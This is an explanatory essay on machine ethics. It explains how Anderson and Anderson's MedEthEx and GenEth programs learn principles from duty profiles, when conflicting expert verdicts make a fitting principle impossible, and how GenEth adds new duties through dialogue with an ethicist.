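# When two dilemmas look identical but experts judge them differently: how machine ethics systems add new duties

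## What is a duty profile, and how does a machine learn from one?

Machine ethics, a field between philosophy and computer science, aims to make the behaviour of machines themselves ethically acceptable, whereas computer ethics has mostly dealt with what people do with machines. A program can only follow an ethical theory that is precise enough to compute, and much of the field's work goes into making theories that precise. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson describe their long-running attempt, in which programs learn ethical rules from experts' verdicts on particular dilemmas.

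For these programs, a dilemma is a choice between two actions. Someone scores each action on a list of duties, using whole numbers to show how strongly it satisfies or violates each one, and the two rows of scores make up the dilemma's duty profile. An ethics expert judges which action is preferable. The program works out a general rule from a few such dilemmas and can then apply it to others. The rule uses only a dilemma's scores, so if experts judge two dilemmas with the same profile differently, it can't match both judgments.

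### Ross's prima facie duties

The idea of a list of duties that can conflict comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross. Kant held that a few duties, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, allow no exceptions. G. E. Moore held that there is only one duty, to produce as much good as possible. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, thought both views too simple. He imagines having promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and being able to prevent a serious accident by not turning up. He should break the promise. Moore would say this is because breaking it produces more good, while Ross says it is because the duty to relieve distress outweighs the duty to keep the promise in those circumstances. The two explanations lead to different conclusions when the stakes are nearly equal. If keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce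 1,001 for somebody else, Ross thinks the promise still binds, but on Moore's theory it does not.

A prima facie duty counts for or against an action, but other duties can outweigh it. It applies to an act because the act is of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise, and it would settle the matter if the act were not also of some other morally significant kind. Ross apologised for the phrase because "prima facie" suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false, while he meant a duty that is real even when other duties outweigh it. Someone who rightly breaks a promise in order to help at an accident still feels some compunction and owes some amends to the person they made it to.

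Ross's list, which he did not claim was complete, has seven entries:

- fidelity, which is keeping one's promises, including the implicit promise not to lie that comes with entering a conversation
- reparation for wrongs one has done
- gratitude, or returning the services that others have done for one
- justice, which Ross takes to be a matter of bringing people's happiness into line with their merit
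- beneficence, which is improving the condition of others
- self-improvement in virtue or intelligence
- non-maleficence, which is not injuring others

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) reduces the number of duties to five, because Ross later includes justice and self-improvement in a general duty to produce as much good as possible.

Anderson and Anderson give an everyday conflict that is harder than Ross's accident. You have promised your elderly parents that you will clean out their overflowing gutters today. As you are leaving, a friend rings to say her car has broken down some way off and she needs a lift, and she reminds you that you owe her a favour. Fidelity is a reason to help your parents, gratitude is a reason to help your friend, and beneficence is a reason to help either. Ross's list identifies the duties at stake, but someone who knows it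 by heart may still not know whom to help.

Ross thought non-maleficence generally more binding than beneficence, and he gave considerable weight to promises, reparation and gratitude. Beyond that he saw no general rules for ranking the duties, and he fell back on Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception. Critics objected that this leaves no principle for finding out what to do. Ross answered that his opponents were no better off, since anyone who counts both knowledge and pleasure as good must also simply judge which of two unlike goods is greater. John Rawls also found such theories unsatisfactory and, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, called a plurality of principles with no reasonable criteria for weighing them "half a conception" of justice.

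Ross's answer doesn't help a programmer because, as Anderson and Anderson point out, a machine has no intuition to fall back on. They think intuition serves people badly too, since people may have no intuition about a given conflict, may have different ones, and tend to favour whichever duty lets them do what suits them. A theory of prima facie duties therefore needs a further principle that settles conflicts. Rawls proposed in 1951 that one should generalise from intuitions about particular cases, test the generalisation on further cases, and repeat. Anderson and Anderson borrowed this method to find the principle, but had a machine do the generalising.

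### Scoring a dilemma

Anderson and Anderson's *GenEth* (2014), a paper on the most general of their programs, defines the parts of a profile exactly. An ethically relevant feature is something an action involves, such as harm, benefit or respect for someone's autonomy. Each feature has a corresponding duty, either to minimise it (harm) or to maximise it (benefit). The degree of a duty in an action is an integer, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if the action violates it. This integer equals the degree to which the feature is present if the duty is to maximise it, and the negative of that degree if the duty is to minimise it. An action is represented as a row of these integers, which on their account is all that matters about it ethically.

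In the Andersons' medical example, a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that his doctor has recommended. The doctor must decide whether to accept the refusal as final or try again to change his mind. *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), by the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, sets out four principles for medicine: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence, beneficence and justice. The duties in this dilemma are the first three. Respect for autonomy depends on whether the patient understands his condition well enough and decides free of outside pressure and inner constraints. The Andersons score each duty from −2 for a strong violation, through 0 for a duty that is not involved, to +2 for strong satisfaction.

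In Anderson and Anderson's example, a patient refuses an antibiotic because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. The antibiotic would probably prevent complications, though not severe ones, and he understands the risk. Accepting his decision scores +2 on autonomy because the decision is fully his own. It scores −1 on each of the other duties because he suffers some avoidable harm and loses some benefit. Questioning his decision scores +1 on each of those duties and only −1 on autonomy, because the doctor would be pressing him rather than forcing him.

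| Duty | Accept | Try again | Differential (accept minus try again) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | +2 | −1 | +3 |
| Nonmaleficence | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Beneficence | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The first two columns of numbers are the duty profile. The last column lists the duty differentials, which the program learns from. Each differential is one action's degree on a duty minus the other action's degree on it. Medical ethicists would accept the refusal, so the tuple (+3, −2, −2), calculated as the preferred action minus the other, is a positive case. Each verdict also supplies a second training example, a negative case in which the first action is not the better one. Here that is (−3, +2, +2), made by reversing the signs.

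### MedEthEx

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, tried this in MedEthEx (Medical Ethics Expert), a proof-of-concept system that handled only the dilemma of the refused treatment. The three duties and the scale allow 18 possible profiles. (The Andersons do not explain this count in their later essay, but it matches 2 × 3 × 3 if accepting the refusal can score +1 or +2 on autonomy and 0, −1 or −2 on each of the other two duties.) Four training cases were enough to obtain a principle that covered all the rest.

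As Anderson and Anderson put it in words, a doctor should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. With the scoring used above, and differentials now taken as *try again* minus *accept*, trying again is preferable when

(Δautonomy ≥ −2 and Δnonmaleficence ≥ 1) or (Δautonomy ≥ −2 and Δbeneficence ≥ 3).

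The patient with religious objections has differentials of (−3, +2, +2). His −3 on autonomy falls below the bound in both halves of the rule, so the doctor should accept his refusal. Suppose instead that he refuses out of an irrational fear of pills. His refusal is then not fully autonomous, so accepting it scores only +1 on autonomy. The differentials become (−2, +2, +2), and the doctor should try again.

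Anderson and Anderson report having proved in 2006 that a weighted sum of the duties, though simpler than thresholds, cannot capture the relations between them. The medical rule shows the difficulty. When a refusal is not fully autonomous and risks some harm but no loss of benefit, (−2, +2, 0), the rule favours trying again, so nonmaleficence must weigh more than autonomy. When a fully autonomous refusal risks severe harm, (−3, +4, 0), the rule favours accepting it, so four times the weight of nonmaleficence must be less than three times the weight of autonomy. No pair of positive weights satisfies both conditions. Under this rule, no amount of harm to the patient can override a fully autonomous refusal.

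The Andersons believe that nobody had stated the principle before, although it was implicit in ethicists' judgments. They also see support for it in Ross, who thought it worse to harm than to fail to help. Similarly, under the rule, any harm justifies a challenge, but a loss of benefit does so only if it is severe. The test was small and covered one type of dilemma. The right answers came from a discussion of similar cases by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, which the Andersons take to reflect a consensus in the field. The 14 remaining profiles show that a compact rule learned from a few settled verdicts can reproduce the rest. The test doesn't establish whether the verdicts are right or whether three duties are enough to describe a patient's refusal.

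### The form of a principle in GenEth

GenEth, the later program, keeps this kind of rule and makes it general. A principle p(a₁, a₂) is a condition that holds when action a₁ is ethically preferable to action a₂. It consists of one or more alternatives joined by "or". Each alternative sets a lower bound v on the differential of every duty, and all its bounds must be met together:

p(a₁, a₂) holds if (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,₁) or … or (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,ₘ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,ₘ)

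Here n is the number of duties and m the number of alternatives. A bound at the bottom of its range excludes no cases, so one can leave it out when stating the rule in words. A principle covers a case if the case meets every bound in at least one alternative.

Anderson and Anderson illustrate the learning with a car whose automatic control may take over from the driver. The first cases involve three duties: to prevent collisions, to stay in lane, and to respect the driver's autonomy. Degrees run from −1 to 1, so differentials run from −2 to 2. In Case 1, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object ahead. The control should leave the driver alone, and the positive case is (0, 0, 2). In Case 2, the driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. The control should take over, and the positive case is (0, 2, −2). In Case 1, the differential for staying in lane is 0 because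 both actions violate that duty equally, so the positive case does not show the violation.

GenEth starts from a principle with every bound at its minimum, (−2, −2, −2), which covers every case, including the negative ones, and so treats all actions as equally preferable. It then raises the bounds until the principle covers no negative case. After Case 1, raising the bound on autonomy to −1 is enough, since the positive case has 2 there and the negative case has −2. But this principle fails on Case 2, because it excludes the positive case, which has −2 on autonomy, and covers the negative case, (0, −2, 2). GenEth therefore starts again from the minimum. Raising the bounds far enough to exclude both negative cases now also excludes the positive case from Case 2, so the program adds a second alternative to cover it, again starting at the minimum and raising the bounds. The result is (−2, −1,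 −1) or (−2, 1, −2), which means that an action is preferable if it does not fall far behind the other on either lane-keeping or autonomy, or if it does better on lane-keeping. The process ends when the principle covers every positive case and no negative one. Because the program raises bounds no further than it must, the principle also gives provisional answers about cases that nobody has entered.

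After six driving cases, the principle has five alternative clauses. One favours the action that keeps better to the speed limit, provided that it is not much worse at preventing harm to people. This allows a driver to speed when rushing a passenger to hospital. Neither of these two duties was among the three that the program started with; it added both with the hospital case.

MedEthEx could not expand in this way. Its designers gave it three duties from a textbook and a five-point scale of their own, and it could only look for relations among those. By 2009 Anderson and Anderson planned to stop assuming that anyone knows the duties and their scales beforehand. They would start by assuming only that a dilemma involves at least one duty. If there turned out to be only one, it would be absolute; if there were several that could conflict, they would be prima facie duties in Ross's sense. GenEth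 follows that plan. It starts with the scheme of features, degrees and duties, but the ones that matter in a given domain are not specified in advance. It determines those with an ethicist as cases come in.

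## Why can no principle fit two identical profiles with opposite verdicts?

A principle in GenEth is a test on a dilemma's duty differentials, so it must give the same result for any two dilemmas with the same differentials. If an expert judges two such dilemmas differently, no principle can match both verdicts.

In Case 2, a driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. The ethicist says to take control, so the positive case is (0, 2, −2) on collisions, lane-keeping and autonomy. Another driver might weave to dodge potholes. If that dilemma gets the same scores but the ethicist says to leave the driver alone, its positive case is (0, −2, 2) and its negative case is (0, 2, −2). A principle that covers (0, 2, −2) then gets the pothole dilemma wrong, and a principle that excludes it gets the original one wrong.

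Any principle whose only input is the tuple would fail in the same way, whether it uses lower bounds, a weighted sum, a neural network or a lookup table. Adding more cases wouldn't help, since the two conflicting examples would stay in the training set.

A single dilemma can make it impossible for any principle to fit the expert's verdicts. If both actions have the same degree on every listed duty, the tuple is (0, 0, 0), which is its own reverse. If an expert still prefers one of the actions, the same tuple is both a positive and a negative case.

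### An ordinary counterexample

Most verdicts that prove a principle wrong are much less serious. The principle GenEth forms from the first two driving cases also fits the third, but not the fourth. In Case 4 of Anderson and Anderson, someone driving alone starts to brake for a bale of hay. He can't change lanes, and a vehicle close behind will run into him if he brakes suddenly. The ethicist says the automatic control should take over. With the speed limit and harm to persons added as the fourth and fifth duties, the positive case is (1, 0, −2, 0, 4).

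The existing principle misclassifies both cases. It excludes the positive case, which is no better on lane-keeping and much worse on autonomy, and it covers the negative case, (−1, 0, 2, 0, −4). GenEth can correct this by adding a clause for any action that does better by at least 1 on preventing collisions, and by adding to one of the old clauses a requirement of at least −3 on preventing harm. The negative case has −4 on that duty, so the new principle no longer covers it. All the earlier verdicts still hold.

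No bound can separate two equal tuples. The repair works because Case 4 differs from the earlier cases on collisions and harm, so a bound can fall between them.

### When does a fitting principle exist?

The Andersons define a principle but do not give a general test for whether one exists for a given set of cases. The derivation below uses only their definitions, but it is not theirs.

If a tuple meets all of a clause's lower bounds, so does every tuple that is at least as large on each duty. For example, a clause that covers (1, 0, −2) also covers (2, 0, −1). So if a negative case equals or exceeds a positive case on every duty, any clause that covers the positive case also covers the negative one. Adding clauses doesn't help, because at least one of them must still cover the positive case.

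Now suppose that no negative case does this. Write one clause for each positive case, using the case's own differentials as the bounds. Each clause covers the case it came from, and it could only cover a negative case that equalled or exceeded that case on every duty. By assumption there are none, so these clauses together fit all the cases. This gives the general condition:

**A fitting principle exists exactly when no negative case equals or exceeds a positive case on every duty.**

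The principle built this way shows only that a fit is possible. It would be a poor guide to new dilemmas, because its bounds are as tight as they can be. In a 2013 paper on GenEth, Anderson and Anderson consider a similar rule for a single duty, which prefers an action only when the differential is exactly 2. They reject it because it leaves no room for untested cases. They settle on a lower bound of 1, which also excludes a differential of 0, where neither action does better.

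Every negative case is a positive case with its signs reversed, so one can also check the condition by adding the differentials of two positive cases duty by duty. If every sum is zero or less, no principle fits both cases. Two identical profiles with opposite verdicts meet this condition because every sum is exactly zero.

A single case can also fail the test if the preferred action does better than the other on no duty, because the reversed case then equals or exceeds the original on every duty. As Anderson and Anderson describe it, GenEth checks for this by accepting a verdict as plausible only if the preferred action satisfies at least one duty more than the other action does, or violates it less. One of their medication cases fails this check at first.

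Verdicts can also conflict when the profiles differ. For the patient who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, the positive case is (+3, −2, −2) on autonomy, nonmaleficence and beneficence, in favour of accepting his refusal. Suppose a second patient refuses a treatment just as autonomously and would lose just as much benefit, but risks no harm, and the ethicist tells the doctor to try again. That positive case is (−3, 0, +2), and the two cases add up to (0, −2, 0). The doctor would have to accept a refusal that risks harm and challenge one that does not, with everything else equal.

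Anderson and Anderson define a contradiction as two cases with the same features to the same degree and different verdicts. The two patients' cases do not meet that definition, so a check based on it would miss them, and the program would then search for a principle that doesn't exist.

A less restricted rule could still fit these two verdicts, such as one under which the doctor should try again only if doing so prevents no harm. But preventing harm would then count against an action, whereas in GenEth doing better on a duty always counts in an action's favour. The two patients' cases therefore rule out only principles that meet GenEth's restriction, while identical tuples with opposite verdicts rule out every rule based on the differentials.

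### The same condition in decision aiding

The condition is well known in decision aiding, a field that builds models of people's preferences from their past choices. Slowinski, Greco and Matarazzo call it the dominance principle in *Rough set and rule-based multicriteria decision aiding*. For rankings, if the differences between one pair of options are at least as good on every criterion as those between another pair, the preference in the first pair should not be weaker than in the second. Replacing criteria with duties gives the condition derived above.

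The simplest example from Slowinski and colleagues concerns school grades. A pupil with medium marks in both mathematics and physics gets a good overall assessment, while a pupil who is good at mathematics and medium at physics gets only a medium one. Although the two descriptions differ, the verdicts conflict because a better mark should not lower the overall result. Slowinski and colleagues suggest that the records may leave something out, such as an opinion a tutor gave only verbally, or that the committee may have changed its mind about how much mathematics should count. They warn against treating such conflicts simply as noise. The marks alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right, and choosing between them is a separate problem.

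Slowinski, Greco and Matarazzo (2002), in *Axiomatization of utility, outranking and decision rule preference models for multiple-criteria classification*, prove a theorem about sorting options into ordered classes by rules that set "at least" conditions, much like GenEth's clauses. Such rules can reproduce a sorting if and only if it respects dominance. The same is true of numerical scores with cut-off points, provided that improving on a criterion never lowers the score. So if GenEth's clauses cannot reproduce a set of verdicts, a more elaborate score of this kind cannot either.

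A monotone rule never turns a yes into a no when a score rises. In *Monotone Classification with Relative Approximations*, the computer scientist Tao (2025) gives a set of points that such a rule can separate perfectly but no weighted sum can. This agrees with the Andersons' earlier finding about medical duties. The list of duties may therefore be complete even if a weighted sum fails to fit the verdicts.

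### What is lost by subtraction

Clashing tuples, like those in the dilemmas so far, do not necessarily mean that the profiles lack a duty. GenEth's principles use only the differences between degrees, and subtraction discards information. In the hay bale case, taking control scores −1 on preventing collisions and leaving the driver alone scores −2, so the differential is 1. Degrees of 2 and 1 would give the same differential, although both actions would then satisfy the duty.

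Here are two invented dilemmas with only two duties. In the first, a crash is unavoidable, and the automatic control would make it less severe. In the second, nobody will crash, but the control would stop the vehicle with more room to spare.

| Dilemma | Collisions: control / driver | Autonomy: control / driver | Differentials (control minus driver) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable crash | −1 / −2 | −1 / +1 | (1, −2) |
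| Safe stop | 2 / 1 | −1 / +1 | (1, −2) |

An ethicist could reasonably say that the control should take over in the first dilemma but not in the second. No principle based on differentials can fit both verdicts, even though the profiles differ and no duty is missing.

Using only differentials can lose a lot of information. On a scale from −2 to 2, two actions can have 25 pairs of degrees on one duty, but only nine differentials. Four of the 25 pairs give a differential of 1. With three duties, there are 15,625 possible profiles but only 729 possible tuples of differentials.

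The differential loses no information when the degrees of the two actions mirror each other, as when one action scores +1 on a duty and the other −1, because it is then twice the first action's degree. In their 2013 paper, Anderson and Anderson use medication dilemmas that have this symmetry and leave dilemmas without it to future research. Some of the driving cases published the following year lack it.

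An expert asked to name a new feature that separates the unavoidable crash from the safe stop might say "emergency". Adding that feature would remove the clash, but it would mostly restore information the original scores already contained.

One could instead compare the degrees themselves. Slowinski and colleagues do this when a scale gives only an order, so that a step from −2 to −1 need not mean as much as a step from 1 to 2. On such a scale, one pair of options dominates another only if its first option is at least as good as the other pair's first option and its second option is no better than the other pair's second. The control and the driver both do better in the safe stop than in the crash, so neither dilemma dominates the other, and a principle can fit both verdicts. However, the program then has twice as many numbers to learn from, and it would probably need more cases to decide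 as many new dilemmas.

### How much does a description leave unsettled?

Rough set theory offers a way to measure these losses. Pawlak and Skowron (2007), in *Rudiments of rough sets*, date the theory to Zdzisław Pawlak's work of 1982. The theory starts from a table in which each row is an object and each column an attribute. Objects with the same values on the chosen attributes are indiscernible, meaning that nobody can tell them apart using those attributes alone, though they may differ in other ways.

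Pawlak, in *Rough Set*, gives an example with six patients, p1 to p6. Grouped by their symptoms, they look like this:

| Temperature | Muscle pain | Headache | Who has flu | Who does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very high | yes | yes | p3 | nobody |
| very high | yes | no | p6 | nobody |
| high | yes | no | p1 | nobody |
| high | no | yes | p2 | p5 |
| normal | yes | no | nobody | p4 |

Patients p2 and p5 have the same symptoms, but only p2 has flu. The symptoms show that p1, p3 and p6 certainly have flu and that p4 certainly does not. Pawlak and Skowron call the patients who certainly have flu the lower approximation of the set of flu cases. The upper approximation also includes the possible cases, p2 and p5, which make up the boundary region. The symptoms are enough to classify four of the six patients with certainty.

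The share depends on which columns are used. With temperature alone it falls to 1/2, because p1 joins p2 and p5 among the patients with a high temperature. With headache alone it is zero. But Pawlak points out that either headache or muscle pain can be dropped from the full table without changing the share.

For ethical dilemmas, the objects are cases, the attributes are degrees on duties, and the verdict replaces the diagnosis. If the share is lower when calculated from the differentials than from the full profiles, the drop is due to subtraction. For the unavoidable crash and the safe stop, the share falls from 1 to 0. Adding a duty can never lower the share calculated from the full profiles, because an extra column can only separate cases that previously had the same profile. A share of 1 does not prove that the listed duties are the right ones, since a column that simply numbered the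 dilemmas would give the same result.

This version of the measure counts only conflicts between identical descriptions. Slowinski and colleagues use a stricter version that also counts violations of dominance. In their example, a company compares eight warehouses on sales staff, quality of goods and location. It uses return on equity to judge whether one warehouse is at least as good as another. There are 64 comparisons, including each warehouse with itself. The differences on the three criteria determine the verdict in only 28 of them (a share of 0.44).

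### The lowest possible error

The share of settled cases doesn't distinguish a clear majority from an even split. Suppose there are ten judgments of one profile, with seven for one action and three for the other. The share is zero, as it would be if they split five to five. Pawlak's rough membership function distinguishes the two splits because it gives the fraction of indiscernible cases that have a given verdict. For the majority verdict here, that fraction is 7/10, compared with 5/10 for either verdict in an even split.

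It also gives the lowest possible error. A rule has to give all ten judgments the same answer, so the best it can do is to side with the seven and be wrong about the other three. For a larger set of judgments, one takes the smaller of the two counts for each profile and adds them up:

lowest error of any rule = sum over all profiles of min(verdicts for one action, verdicts for the other)

In the table of patients, a rule must be wrong about either p2 or p5, so the minimum is one error in six. The minimum may be higher for a rule based on differentials, where the judgments are grouped by tuple instead of by profile.

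The lowest possible error may be higher still for GenEth's kind of principle, because violations of dominance add errors. The two patients who refused treatment have different tuples, so an unrestricted rule can get both verdicts right, but a GenEth principle must get at least one wrong. Tao calls the lowest error of any monotone rule k*, and his definition allows identical points with different labels. If k* is zero, a monotone rule can fit every label. Once all the labels are known, an algorithm can find the best monotone rule in time polynomial in the number of points and dimensions. An earlier paper, *Monotone Extensions of Boolean Data Sets*, makes the same distinction between an error-free fit and a best fit for yes-or-no attributes.

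The labels can be hard to get, since in ethics each one is an expert's judgment. Tao proves that, in the worst case, any method with a better than two-thirds chance of finding the best monotone rule needs a number of labels proportional to the size of the whole set, even with a single dimension.

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth by putting 28 questions to five ethicists and comparing their 140 answers with GenEth's. The answers matched in 123 cases, or about 88%. On every question, most of the ethicists agreed with GenEth, so all 17 mismatches were minority answers, and no program that gives one answer per question could have made fewer errors. The test was fairly easy, though, because about 60% of the questions came from the training cases, and one of the ethicists, who agreed with GenEth every time, worked on the project.

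Those 17 answers were disagreements between ethicists about the same dilemmas. If the ethicists all had the same situation in mind, adding a duty could not have separated their answers, because each action would get the same score on that duty regardless of who was judging. (The Andersons think clearer wording would have reduced the disagreement, which suggests the ethicists may have pictured different situations.) Similarly, a new duty could separate ten judgments split seven to three if they concern different dilemmas that share a profile, but not if ten experts have judged a single dilemma.

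## How does GenEth get a new duty from the expert?

In 2009, four years before publishing GenEth's medication example, Anderson and Anderson wrote that a machine would need to extend its list of duties whenever two dilemmas seemed to have the same profile but ethicists recommended different actions. Either one dilemma has an ethically relevant feature that the other lacks and nobody has mentioned yet, or the scale is too coarse to show a difference in degree. A program can detect the clash by comparing numbers, but a person has to look at the situations behind the numbers and say what is missing. *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2011) therefore presents the learning of features, duties and principles as a dialogue with ethicists. GenEth also lets the ethicist resolve a clash by changing one of the verdicts.

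In the example, a system reminds patients to take their medication. When a patient doesn't take it, the system must either notify a human overseer or not. GenEth starts with only a description of the dilemma and the names of the two actions.

### Harm, and a benefit that the patient doesn't want

In Case 1, the patient refuses a medicine and will come to harm without it. The ethicist says the system should notify the overseer and names harm as the relevant feature, since harm is present if it does not.

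GenEth turns features into duties by a mechanical rule. If a feature is present in the preferred action or absent from the other one, the duty is to maximise it. If it is absent from the preferred action or present in the other one, the duty is to minimise it. Harm is present in the action that the ethicist rejected, so GenEth proposes a duty to minimise harm, and the ethicist confirms it. The program then sets up the smallest scale that can show a difference, from −1 to +1, and scores notifying +1 and not notifying −1. The differential is 2 in the positive case and −2 in the negative case. Raising the lower bound by one step is enough to separate them:

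Δharm ≥ −1

Every verdict so far has been to notify. When the user asks for guidance, GenEth therefore prompts for a case in which the system should not notify. In Case 2, the medicine would make the patient slightly more comfortable, but the patient doesn't want it. The ethicist says not to notify and names benefit as the relevant feature.

Benefit is absent from the preferred action, so the mechanical rule leads GenEth to wrongly propose a duty to minimise benefit. The ethicist rejects this, and GenEth switches to a duty to maximise benefit, with +1 for notifying and −1 for not notifying. The preferred action is then worse on benefit and no better on any other duty, so it fails the plausibility check described earlier. Anderson and Anderson treat a wrong guess about whether to minimise or maximise as a sign that the case description is incomplete. This makes sense, because someone who prefers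 the action with less of a good thing must have some other reason to prefer it.

A finer scale can't provide a reason to prefer not notifying, since that action would still score lower on benefit. GenEth determines this from the case involving only one duty, and prompts the ethicist for another feature of not notifying. The ethicist answers that it respects the patient's autonomy. GenEth then infers a duty to maximise respect for autonomy, with +1 for not notifying and −1 for notifying. The positive case is now (0, −2, 2) for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order.

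GenEth then asks the ethicist to look at Case 1 again. Notifying the overseer goes against the patient's wishes there too, so the ethicist enters the same scores for autonomy, and Case 1 becomes (2, 0, −2). The principle that fits both cases is:

Δharm ≥ 1
or (Δharm ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1)

Anderson and Anderson write this as a rule for preferring notifying to not notifying, but it must also work for preferring not notifying to notifying. Each differential is the value for the action being tested minus the value for the other action. Notifying satisfies the first clause in Case 1, and not notifying satisfies the second clause in Case 2.

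The clause that lets harm override autonomy exists only because the ethicist went back to Case 1 and scored it on the new duty, autonomy. If the ethicist had left autonomy at 0 there, the second clause alone would have fitted both cases. But that clause would not have favored either action for a patient who refuses a medicine and will come to harm, because notifying falls too far behind on autonomy and not notifying falls too far behind on harm.

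### A considerable benefit

Benefit is now on the list of duties, but the principle doesn't include it. GenEth prompts the ethicist for a case in which the preferred action satisfies this duty better. In Case 3, the patient doesn't want to take a medicine that would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and the ethicist says to notify.

This is the first contradiction between two dilemmas. On a scale from −1 to +1, Cases 2 and 3 have the same profile:

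| Duty | Notify | Do not notify |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise harm | 0 | 0 |
| Maximise benefit | +1 | −1 |
| Maximise respect for autonomy | −1 | +1 |

GenEth asks the ethicist to change a verdict or find a difference of kind or degree. The ethicist decides that the benefit scale needs to be wider, and scores Case 3 at +2 for notifying and −2 for not notifying. Case 2 keeps its old scores. Case 3 is now (0, 4, −2), and the principle gains a clause:

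Δharm ≥ 1
or Δbenefit ≥ 3
or (Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1)

The 3 comes from Case 2, where notifying is ahead by 2 on benefit but is still the wrong choice. The bound has to be higher than 2, and 3 is the next whole number. The ethicist never judged a case with a differential of 3. No such case is possible in this example, because one action's score is always the negative of the other's, which makes every differential even.

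Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, doubt that scores like these can protect autonomy when the benefits become very large. They imagine a company that gets an innocent manager jailed to satisfy the media and boost its share price. They argue that if the total benefit is 10,000, the system must score the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001 to reject the plan, although −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. This objection works against a principle that adds up scores, which GenEth's clauses don't do. If the benefit clause also required an autonomy differential of at least −3, it would still cover Case 3, but it would not cover jailing the manager (−2 against +2, a differential of −4), however many shareholders gained. The principle above has no such requirement because none of its cases involves so serious a violation, so an ethicist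 would have to enter a case that does.

### A patient who does not respond

The first three cases reconstructed the Andersons' earlier medical work. In Case 4, which was new, the medicine would again bring only a small benefit, but the patient doesn't respond to the reminder at all. The ethicist says to notify the overseer, because the overseer needs to know that the patient is not responding.

The scores for harm, benefit and autonomy are the same as in Case 2, where the verdict was not to notify. The ethicist looks at the two cases and says that the new one involves an absence of interaction. GenEth infers a duty to maximise interaction, on a scale from −1 to +1, and the ethicist supplies values for it in the two contradicting cases. (Whether interaction is really a duty of its own is a separate question.) In Case 4, notifying now scores (0, 1, −1, 1) for harm, benefit, autonomy and interaction,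 and not notifying scores (0, −1, 1, −1). The positive case is the difference:

(0, 2, −2, 2)

The final principle has four clauses:

1. Δharm ≥ 1
2. or Δinteraction ≥ 1
3. or Δbenefit ≥ 3
4. or (Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1 and Δinteraction ≥ −1)

Anderson and Anderson print the complete tuple only for Case 4. If Case 1 does not involve benefit, the positive cases are as follows.

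| Case | Preferred action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm without the medicine | notify | 2 | 0 | −2 | not printed |
| 2. Small benefit, patient declines | do not notify | 0 | −2 | 2 | not printed |
| 3. Considerable benefit, patient declines | notify | 0 | 4 | −2 | not printed |
| 4. Small benefit, no response | notify | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

The principle limits the possible missing values. Let *x* be the interaction differential in Case 2 (not notifying minus notifying). The positive case, (0, −2, 2, *x*), passes the fourth clause if *x* is at least −1. The negative case, (0, 2, −2, −*x*), fails the first, third and fourth clauses whatever *x* is, but passes the second if *x* is −1 or less. A principle that fits must cover the positive case and exclude the negative one, so *x* must be 0, 1 or 2.

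With mirrored scores, only 0 and 2 remain. A value of 2 would mean the patient gets more interaction if nobody calls the overseer. The natural value is 0, because this patient has answered the reminder and interaction is not at stake. The same reasoning shows that the preferred action can't do worse on interaction in Cases 1 and 3 either, and 0 fits both.

Only one of the four duties came from a contradiction between two dilemmas. The ethicist named harm and benefit when first describing a case, and autonomy came up because Case 2 made no sense without it. Case 3 did contradict an earlier case, but this led to a wider scale rather than a new duty. In the driving example, the trip to the hospital also added two duties without a contradiction.

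### Asking for trouble

GenEth doesn't wait for contradictions to turn up. When the user asks for guidance, it can request three kinds of case:

- one whose preferred action is the opposite of the preferred action in an existing case
- one that contradicts an existing case
- one that involves a duty, or a combination of duties, that the principle does not yet cover

Case 2 was a response to the first kind of request. Case 3 was a response to the third and also turned out to be a contradiction.

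The program can't write a contradictory case itself, because its features don't include whatever makes the second verdict different. It can specify the numbers and verdict the case must have, but a person has to think of a situation that matches them. How quickly the list of duties grows therefore depends partly on the ethicist's imagination.

Requests for new combinations are useful because four cases leave many dilemmas unresolved. With mirrored scores on these scales, there are 67 possible dilemmas in which the two actions differ on at least one duty, counting a dilemma and its reverse as one. The final principle picks one action in 42 of them. In the other 25, it favours each action over the other, which in GenEth amounts to a tie. For example, it gives a tie if notifying would bring a small benefit and nothing counts against it. It also gives a tie if one action is better on harm and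 the other on interaction, because no ethicist has entered a case in which those two duties conflict. Any of these ties would be sensible to ask about next.

### Why the representation is "dynamic"

Most programs that learn from tables have a fixed set of columns. Anderson and Anderson cite the computer scientist Quinlan, who counted this among the weaknesses of describing objects by lists of attributes. They reply that it doesn't apply to GenEth because its representation is dynamic, with the number of features and their ranges expanding and contracting to suit the current set of cases. They took the idea from a 2006 article by Alan Bundy and Fiona McNeill, *Representation as a Fluent*. (In AI, a fluent is something whose value can change over time, such as the position of a robot, and the title applies the term to the representation itself.)

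A new duty adds a column to the table, which leaves an empty cell for every old case. In the medication example, the ethicist filled in autonomy for Case 1 by hand, and interaction for the two cases that clashed. In the driving example, the trip to the hospital added two duties, and the two cases before it have 0 on both. A 0 is often right, but it is still a judgment, and a wrong 0 can leave out the conflict that the principle is supposed to settle, as Case 1 shows.

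Users can also delete features from the table without entering a case. Ethicists can add any number of duties, but the form of the description is fixed, so they can't tell the program that a feature is good in some situations and bad in others.

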